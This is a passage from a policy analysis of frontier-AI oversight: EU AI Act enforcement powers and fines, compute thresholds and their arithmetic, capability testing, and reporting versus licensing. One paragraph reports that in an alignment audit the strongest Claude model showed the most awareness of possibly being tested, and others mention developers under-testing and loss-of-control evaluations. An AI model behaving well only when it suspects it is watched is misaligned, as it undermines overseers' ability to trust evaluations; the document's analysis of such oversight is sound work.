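Samwald and colleagues state at the outset that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. Under the regulation, the Commission can no longer use an implementing act, a formal legal measure, to approve codes, but companies can still rely on a code that officials have assessed as adequate.

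Companies that sign the Code of Practice benefit mostly from how officials treat them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more information requests and more detailed questions. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also expected smaller fines for signatories. The Act partly supports this, since the Commission must consider a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine. Signatories also sit on a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that works to have the Code applied consistently.

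This arrangement makes the Code less voluntary than it looks. A company can legally refuse to sign, but it then has to work out its own way to comply and can expect closer questioning.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025, generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The later deadline does little for the leading developers, because their newest models all came out after the 2025 cutoff.

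The first formal step is an information request under Article 91. European Commission officials may ask for more than the documentation a company already keeps, but they must connect each question to a duty in the Act, which is a clearer limit than the "other information" in the proposed American rule. They must also specify what they want, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is misleading.

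The next step is for the AI Office to evaluate the model with access to it. The Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Under Article 92, the Office can investigate systemic risks after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarified how far this access can go. Officials may request access to the model's weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs it, and may ask to inspect and alter the state of the system while they use it. Their access can extend to everything the company's own employees can access. It must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the company may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder it.

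The regulation also lets the Commission require a company to turn off logging of evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This would keep the company from learning the tests and preparing its next model for them. But the same logs could help the company notice someone stealing its model weights, so the rule adds a security risk while outsiders have unusually deep access.

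When the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object that an expert does not meet the Act's criteria. Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them.

Article 93 gives the European Commission its strongest powers, which range from requesting safeguards to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The general power to make a developer comply covers only Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation and with foreign developers' representatives in the EU. It leaves out the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can request safeguards only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but a withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, Article 93 therefore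 sets a lower threshold for removing a dangerous model than for requesting safeguards. In practice, the Commission would find a recall hard to defend if it had not considered milder measures, and it can fine a breach of Article 55 directly.

If a company proposes safeguards during what the Act calls a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter without issuing an order. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

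The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the law, and the measures can include preventing a model "from being made available on the market". This wording seems broad enough to cover a first release, so an early Model Report that describes an alarming result could in principle lead to an order before launch.

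A developer that hears nothing may still go ahead, so this isn't licensing, but it brings the Commission closer to control over release than Articles 91 to 93 do by themselves. The July regulation may also be open to legal challenge. It is based on Articles 92 and 101, which let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, but neither article mentions an interim ban.

### Fines

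Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion.

The same maximum fine applies whether a company breaks its safety duties, misleads officials, denies them access to a model or ignores a measure they have requested. A developer therefore doesn't face a lower maximum for hiding a bad test result than for breaking its safety duties. The proposed American rule, by comparison, relied on a maximum fine of $10,000 and possible imprisonment.

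The Commission can fine a company only for intentional or negligent conduct. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and time spent in court does not count. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

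### How the AI Office works

The AI Office prefers to start with talks and use its formal powers only when talking is not enough. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first choice for assessing compliance and clearing up questions. The office held such talks with developers throughout the year before it could impose fines, and planned to continue or intensify them afterwards.

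This approach lets engineers on both sides discuss how a test works without drafting legal submissions, and a developer may admit uncertainty more readily when a fine is not the next step. The possibility of a formal request gives the Office some leverage even if it never sends one. Declining to take part would not count as refusing a request under Article 91, but Article 53 also obliges developers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary.

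The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot tell a demanding conversation from a friendly one. Christoph argues that early formal action can change companies' behavior even without fines, and cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act's main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but according to Christoph, platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality took it more seriously.

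The platform team had more staff and years of experience with competition cases. Christoph describes the unit that supervises models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the policy organization Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Staff numbers matter because a Model Report is long, technical and one-sided. Checking it properly means asking whether the tests could have missed something, and sometimes rerunning them.

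The Digital Omnibus widened the AI Office's responsibility for AI systems, the products built on general-purpose models, but left its powers over the models themselves unchanged. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, as amended in July 2026, the Office alone supervises most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. OpenAI's ChatGPT is an example. National authorities still supervise systems in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. They also generally supervise products that unrelated companies build on OpenAI's models.

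The Office is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Office has already set up ways to complain about such systems. The Office can therefore oversee AI in Meta's products even though Meta refused to sign the Code. Under the Omnibus, however, officials need the company's consent to use information gathered under the platform law to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa.

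The Commission now controls market entry for some systems. When a high-risk system under the Office's supervision needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment and must assign it to accredited bodies. This approval applies to particular uses of AI, not to the underlying general-purpose model.

When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a suspected breach, the Office has four months to say whether it will act. A recital in the Omnibus says the Commission should give the Office adequate money and equipment and enough permanent expert staff, but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process.

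## How a model comes to be covered

The reporting duties apply only to certain models, which lawmakers can identify by the computing power used to train them, by their capabilities in tests, or by letting an official name them. The EU's AI Act combines all three. The 2023 American order defined the relevant models by capability but identified them by computing power. It let an official change the computing threshold but gave no express power to designate an individual model.

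### The compute thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, most models | 10^26 operations | Duty to report |
| 2023 US order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 operations | Duty to report |
| 2023 US order, computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Duty to report |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Indication that a model is general-purpose |
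| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | State duties for frontier models |

10^26 is ten times 10^25, so a cluster that takes about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations reaches 10^25 in about 28 hours.

The order's text in the Federal Register sets a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, but they work directly with sequences that could be used in a weapon. Training a model with 20 billion weights on a trillion units of sequence would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, just over the threshold.

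Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. The EU's 10^23 figure is unrelated to biology. These criteria are only an indication, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but only transcribes speech is still too narrow to count as general-purpose.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, falls between the main American and European thresholds. Its largest version has 405 billion weights, also called parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives:

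6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The training compute for Meta's model was nearly four times the EU threshold and 38% of the American one. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware. Suppose it runs 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 70 days at 40% of capacity. The total is about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, close to the figure for Llama. The Commission's guidelines accept either method.

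When a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the rule of thumb should count only those weights. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion weights would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and lead to the wrong conclusion that the model was covered.

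### What goes into the count

Developers now do much of their work on a model after the main training run, so a model's compute total depends on which later steps count. The 2023 order did not specify this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed 2024 rule defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the better ones. California's law also includes both and adds the compute used for any earlier model the developer built on, so giving an improved version a new name does not reset the count.

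Fine-tuning usually adds very little compute. If another company trained the largest Llama 3.1 on a further 10 billion tokens of specialist text, it would use about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original total. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Almost everyone who adapts an open model stays far below this threshold. This spares thousands of small businesses, but it also exempts anyone who makes a model more dangerous with little compute.

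Heavy reinforcement learning can move a model across the EU threshold. A model with 100 billion weights might finish its main training run at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, then generate 6 trillion tokens of attempts at mathematics and programming problems. Generating them takes about two operations per weight per token, or 1.2 × 10^24. Learning from every attempt takes about six more operations per weight per token, or 3.6 × 10^24. The total is now 1.08 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold. If the developer discarded three quarters of the attempts and learned from the rest, the total would be 8.1 × 10^24, which is below it. An estimate based only on the size of the model and its original dataset would leave out the computation used in reinforcement learning.

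Distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is the hardest case. Take a student with 20 billion weights that learns from 5 trillion tokens written by the largest Llama 3.1:

- The student's own training takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Adding the compute the teacher used to write the text brings the total to about 4.7 × 10^24.
- Adding the teacher's original training brings it to about 4.3 × 10^25.

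Only the last total exceeds the EU threshold. The AI Act's recital on the subject counts the generation of synthetic data, which supports the middle figure, but it does not mention the training of a teacher. There is a good reason to exclude that training, since counting it would make every small model distilled from a large one a frontier model. But the student may inherit much of the teacher's ability. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

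The type of arithmetic also matters slightly. The American order counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not have lowered its total by switching to integers. The EU counts only floating-point operations, which it defines in almost the same words as the order. Neither rule adjusts for precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers, although chips can do the 8-bit kind much faster.

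### Who can move the thresholds

Under Section 4.2(b) of the American order, the Secretary of Commerce could replace the initial thresholds. She had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but she did not need their agreement or a vote in Congress. The section set no criteria for choosing a new threshold. A Secretary could have lowered it to 10^24 and required many more companies to report, or raised it until nobody had to. Anyone who objected could have commented on a proposed rule or challenged the choice in court as arbitrary.

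California decided against giving an official this kind of power. An earlier version of its bill would have let the attorney general change, by regulation, which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced this with an annual report in which the Department of Technology can recommend, but not adopt, a new definition.

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which adjusts details of a law without reopening the whole text. Article 51 of the AI Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to do so. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, has three months to block a delegated act and can extend that period by three more, so even a well-founded change may take some time.

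The Commission has a quicker way to bring in a single model. It can designate the model as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, even if the model took less than 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or indirect signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
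- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including biological sequences;
- test results, including how independently the model can work and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not rank these criteria, and it sets no numerical threshold for most of them. The exception is market reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. A designation can rest on a model's impact as well as its capabilities, so the Commission could in principle designate a very popular model that is not especially capable. The list leaves officials considerable room for judgment, but it prevents them from relying on a secret test or an unstated reason.

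How a provider can contest its status depends on how the model came to be covered. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the provider can argue for an exception in its notification, but it bears the burden of proof and the Commission may reject the argument.

If the Commission designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. That is a long wait, because the provider may have replaced the model by then. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong when it made the decision would do better to go to the EU's courts, where it normally has two months to bring a case. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk, so outsiders can at least see how it has used the power.

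### High-risk systems are a separate category

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, which people confuse with models that carry systemic risk because the names are similar. A system is high-risk because of its use, whatever its size. A program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a laptop could train it in an hour. Using a frontier model to write poems does not make it high-risk, even if it carries systemic risk.

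Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes into the category. The first is for AI in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, such as certain machines and medical devices. The second is for AI with sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring, education, policing, border control and the courts.

A provider can decide for itself that a system in one of the Annex III areas is exempt because it poses no significant risk. For example, the system may only do a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date, or tidy up work a person has already finished. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies for this exemption. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the claim later and fine a company that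 misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

Anyone can read much of the database in which high-risk AI systems are registered, whereas a notification that a frontier model has passed 10^25 FLOP goes to the Commission. But a database entry mainly describes what a system is for, and contains nothing like the evidence in a Model Report.

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models kept their earlier dates. In late 2026, a developer may therefore have to report on its frontier model while a company that uses the model to screen job applicants doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk rules.

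### The case for using compute

A developer can estimate compute before training, so it can tell months ahead whether it will have to report, and can hire people and arrange tests accordingly. Officials who receive early notice can also prepare.

A numerical threshold also leaves less to argue about. A company's chip records and electricity bills provide evidence of whether it used more than 10^25 operations, and nobody has to define "dangerous" first. An official who disliked a company's politics could not use a published threshold to single it out, since the same number applies to its competitors.

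A compute threshold also excludes most small firms, at least for now. At $2 an hour for a chip running at the speed assumed above, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. Universities and ordinary software companies do not spend that much on one training run, but a well-funded startup might spend $14 million, and the price falls as chips improve.

This is why critics object to lower thresholds. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would apply above 10^25 operations, and he warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The cost figures partly support his worry about startups, but "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration for the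 near future. Lawmakers can also protect small companies by exempting those below a certain revenue, as some states do for their stricter duties.

The number of covered models is growing. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP. Far fewer had passed 10^26, with xAI's Grok 3 among the first. Both counts relied heavily on estimates because many developers keep their training compute secret. There is no firm public count for late 2026.

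When California passed its law, lawyers expected its scope to widen in the same way. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that more models could cross the threshold as computing advanced and investment continued. A year later, Anthropic's figures suggested the opposite problem.

### Frontier models below the American threshold

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Many had used considerably fewer. Kaplan attributed this to better algorithms, which he said had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology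 outlet's account of the article, he thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research.

The figures appear to cover more than the first stage of training, which makes them more meaningful. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning and other work after the main run. The count matches California's definition in this respect.

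It is less clear whether the count includes compute used to write synthetic training data, or to train a teacher model or an earlier model that a newer one builds on. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments and synthetic data. Some of that compute improves a model but may not be counted in the total for its training run. A Claude model could therefore be below 10^26 by Anthropic's count and above it by the EU's method, which includes synthetic data.

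In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, might be exceptions that used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. If he is right, the American threshold would have covered the company's strongest models but missed many of those just below them. That would be a milder failure than missing the frontier altogether, but still a serious one, because models below the top tier can also be dangerous.

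Nesov's comment shows how hard it is to check compute from outside a company. He had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10^26 operations, and after Anthropic's disclosure he roughly halved his estimate of the hardware involved. McCandlish also said that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. The number is hard to dispute for an official who can see the company's records, but everyone else has to estimate it from prices, speed and chip supplies.

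If the 2023 order had still been in force with its original threshold, Anthropic could have released several leading models without reporting them under the compute rule. The same gap now exists in California and New York. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, so its disclosure also supports its own policy proposal. But the proposal would bring more of Anthropic's models under the law, so it is hard to dismiss as self-serving on that ground alone.

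A model that used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Anthropic has not published a lower limit, so some of its models could fall below the threshold. The Act can still cover such models, because compute creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Under the Act, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, however little compute it took. A company that reached the frontier with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would still have to notify the Commission. No one could tell this from its compute records, so someone would have to compare the model with its rivals.

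The same definition can help the developer of an older model. Llama 3.1 was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but is far behind the frontier of late 2026. A company that released an equivalent model now could reasonably argue that the presumption should not apply. A fixed threshold can thus include a weak model and leave out a strong one in the same year.

This drift is predictable because better software lets developers reach the same level of ability with less compute, an effect Epoch AI measures as "software efficiency". If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, putting a model with that ability below both main thresholds. Lowering the threshold to cover that model would also cover many harmless models that used their compute less efficiently.

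### Testing what a model can do

The obvious alternative is to measure the abilities that worry governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to do this for biological weapons. Testers have novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Some developers have already named capabilities they would treat as intolerable without enough safeguards, so a law could build on existing practice.

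Such a test measures the danger much more directly than a count of arithmetic operations does, but it requires decisions on which reasonable people could disagree. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it. An official could call this a doubling of the risk, or a modest gain of ten percentage points in a simulation that leaves out the hardest practical steps. A law would have to state how large a gain is too large, how skilled the novices should be, and how hard the testers must try to get the model's best performance.

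The developer also has an incentive to test less thoroughly if a high score brings new duties. It can run a short test, give the model poor tools and truthfully report a low score. Compute is harder to understate without falsifying records. The model's own behavior may also affect the result. 机器之心 reports that in an alignment audit of four recent Claude models, the strongest also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which makes its good behavior in the audit harder to interpret.

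Fixed capability tests become outdated, just as compute thresholds do. The newsletter Understanding AI shows this with MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. By 2025, GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%, close to the practical maximum of about 93%, since roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A legal threshold of 85% would have singled out frontier models for a short time, but then almost every new model would have exceeded it, including many that nobody considered dangerous.

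A broader measure, such as pretraining loss, might last longer. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. A reporting rule could use the same measure. It is available earlier than most test results, and no model can make it useless by reaching a perfect score.

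Kaplan objected that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, and OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. 机器之心 gives their loss alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

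A threshold of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argued that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, because customers don't choose a model for its loss. To lower its score on a broad index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the result. This is a good argument for testing finished models, though doing so gives up the early warning that made loss attractive.

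### A fixed number or someone's judgment

With a published numerical threshold, companies can tell whether they are covered and officials have little choice about whom to cover, but the threshold will become less accurate every year. A capability test can keep up with the technology, but someone has to choose the test, run or check it, and decide what score is high enough. The 2026 American order relies most on such judgments, since officials identify covered models with the help of a classified process.

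The EU's combination of a compute threshold and designation by the Commission is a reasonable compromise on paper. Most developers can calculate whether they are presumptively covered, and the Commission can still designate an efficient model that falls below the threshold. The more often efficient models stay below 10^25 FLOP, however, the more the system will depend on designation, and the less the threshold will protect against arbitrary choices. More designations would also require staff who can test models well enough to defend each decision in court.

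Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by using compute only to decide who must run tests. A company above a low compute threshold, and perhaps a revenue limit, would have to test its model and report the scores. Heavier duties would depend on the results. The tests could still be disputed, but a harmless developer wrongly covered by the threshold would face some testing and paperwork instead of the full set of duties.

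By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on whether to change the definition of a frontier model, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The definition must keep up with technological developments, but the statute, reprinted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, also tells the department to aim for one that is simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on capability tests is hard to apply before training and hard to keep simple, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that compute is harder for outsiders to verify than its supporters assumed.

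California may come to depend less on the definition. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Frontier models could then no longer escape coverage by falling below a threshold, but the state would also regulate many companies that the current law deliberately leaves out.

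## The case that reporting makes developers answerable

Supporters value reporting requirements mainly because they can alert officials to dangerous abilities earlier. A developer can see what a model does during training and testing, often months before anyone outside the company can use it. Without a duty to report, officials learn of a dangerous ability when the company chooses to mention it or when somebody gets hurt.

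### Learning from accidents

*Frontier AI Regulation* bases its case for government involvement on three features of frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and abilities spread quickly from one developer to others. In February 2023, for example, Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMa model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. If that model had been dangerous, an official who read about it in the news could have done very little. Thieves can also take a model before its release, so supporters want reporting to begin during development.

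Records of past accidents leave out much of what officials need. In 2024 the AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI set up, held more than 2,000 reports of harm. But Kolt and colleagues point out that it covered only tangible harm from AI systems already in use. Suppose testers find that an unreleased model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, and the company adds a filter that stops it. Because nobody is hurt, the database doesn't record the case, and another company with a similar model doesn't learn of the danger.

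Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share such findings with each other as well as with officials. Only companies that contributed would receive anything, and commercially sensitive details about how a model was built would go only to the government. The Commerce Department's national defense case for its 2024 rule also rested on information that only the companies had.

### Why supporters do not rely on promises

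Developers have made many voluntary promises. Before the US government required any reports, several told it that they would disclose what their systems could and could not do. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

Developers find promises hardest to keep when a competitor is close behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Two months later he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wrote that this is a long time when the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months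 apart".

Reporting an alarming test result can also damage a company's reputation, invite lawsuits or reveal something useful to a rival. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to hesitate unless they know that their competitors will take the same risks. A legal duty largely solves this problem because it applies to all of them. Kolt and colleagues also suggest a voluntary version, in which companies pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they report in good faith. But a company with a sufficiently embarrassing result could give up the deposit rather than report it.

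Amodei still believes that companies can influence each other by example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. But he does not think self-regulation is enough, because "the defection of one company" could endanger the public, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

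In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether such companies should police themselves at all. A promise that carries no penalty is weak protection whatever Anthropic's motives are, so the case for a legal duty doesn't depend on whether Karpf or Amodei is right about them.

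### A record to judge by

Suppose a company reports in June that its model gives novices no more help making toxins than a web search does, and describes the test behind this claim. In September the police find that someone with no training has used the model to make a toxin. Officials can then ask whether the test was poor, whether the company left out results it knew of, or whether it changed the model after June. Without the report, the company could more easily say that nobody had foreseen the danger.

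The EU's Code of Practice makes such a record more useful by having companies name the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would fail. If a company does this honestly, officials know in advance what to check for.

Kolt and colleagues propose that the law punish negligent as well as deliberate misreporting. If it punished only deliberate lies, a company could protect itself by not checking its own figures. Penalties for negligence give companies a reason to check their reports before submitting them. *Frontier AI Regulation* compares reporting duties with a 1934 US law that requires companies to disclose specific financial information quarterly and annually.

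A company's report helps officials hold it to account only if it contains specific commitments. Officials can do little with a promise to take risks seriously, but they can hold a company to a promise to stop training if a model passes a named test. Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and new laws are making such frameworks part of their reporting requirements. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to assess what each framework commits its company to.

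Reporting depends on testing, and Kolt and colleagues warn that some developers may test less rigorously if they have to disclose the results. The EU reduces this risk by requiring tests. The paper also suggests safe harbors, which would protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme.

A broad safe harbor would undermine the purpose of the record, however, because a company would have less to fear from its admissions if nobody could use the report against it. A narrower version might bar lawsuits over the disclosure itself but leave the company liable for the harm its model causes and for false statements in the report. That would keep most of the incentive to be candid without excusing carelessness.

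### Reporting compared with licensing

Licensing had prominent supporters when this debate began. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in the US Senate in favor of licensing requirements. Jason Matheny, who led the research organization RAND, told senators that "we need a licensing regime". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licenses that would depend on a company's risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting.

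*Frontier AI Regulation* treated licensing as a later step, justified only for the riskiest AI, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It said that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger, but that governments could consider collecting more information immediately.

One reason for this order is that a licensing authority has to know what a safe model looks like. In aviation or medicine, officials can draw on decades of accepted tests. The paper described safety standards for frontier models as barely begun, so officials deciding on licenses would often have had to guess. A wrong guess would either keep a useful product from the public or lend the government's authority to a dangerous one. Reporting can start without agreed tests because a company can describe whatever tests it has run, although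 the results are then harder to compare.

Mistakes also do less harm under a reporting duty than under licensing. A developer wrongly required to report on a harmless model loses some staff time, but if a licensing office takes an extra six weeks over that model, the developer may lose much of its lead over its rivals.

Reports can also show whether stricter rules are necessary. If they describe many models with dangerous abilities and poor safeguards, lawmakers have evidence for licensing. Lawmakers may decide licensing is unnecessary if the reports don't show this pattern. Kolt and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a report of new hacking or biological abilities leads national security experts to propose further tests or new safeguards.

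This gradual approach works badly if the first serious mistake is irreversible, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights. *Frontier AI Regulation* recognized this problem and considered licensing the development of models as well as their release, partly because companies use some models internally and may never sell them. Reporting places a light burden on developers because it leaves the decision with them. That is reasonable as long as society can recover from the worst decision a developer is likely to make. Supporters of starting with reports need to say which findings in a report would lead them to ask for stricter rules.

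A government could also test models itself without the power to block them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines one such framework, in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, would have to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, having the government run assessments could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

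### Amodei's proposal of November 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* noted that California and New York already required developers to publish safety frameworks and descriptions of their models' abilities and risks. It proposed adding regular reports on a company's overall level of risk and regular work by independent evaluators.

On November 30 Amodei went considerably further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law with five elements:

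- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a frontier model whenever it began training one or putting one to use internally. It would have to disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. Auditors would also stage cyberattacks to find out whether someone could steal the weights, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*.
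- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own.
- **Pacing.** The government would block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

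Only the risk assessments and incident disclosures resemble the 2023 reporting duties. The testing provisions would let the government block a commercial release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

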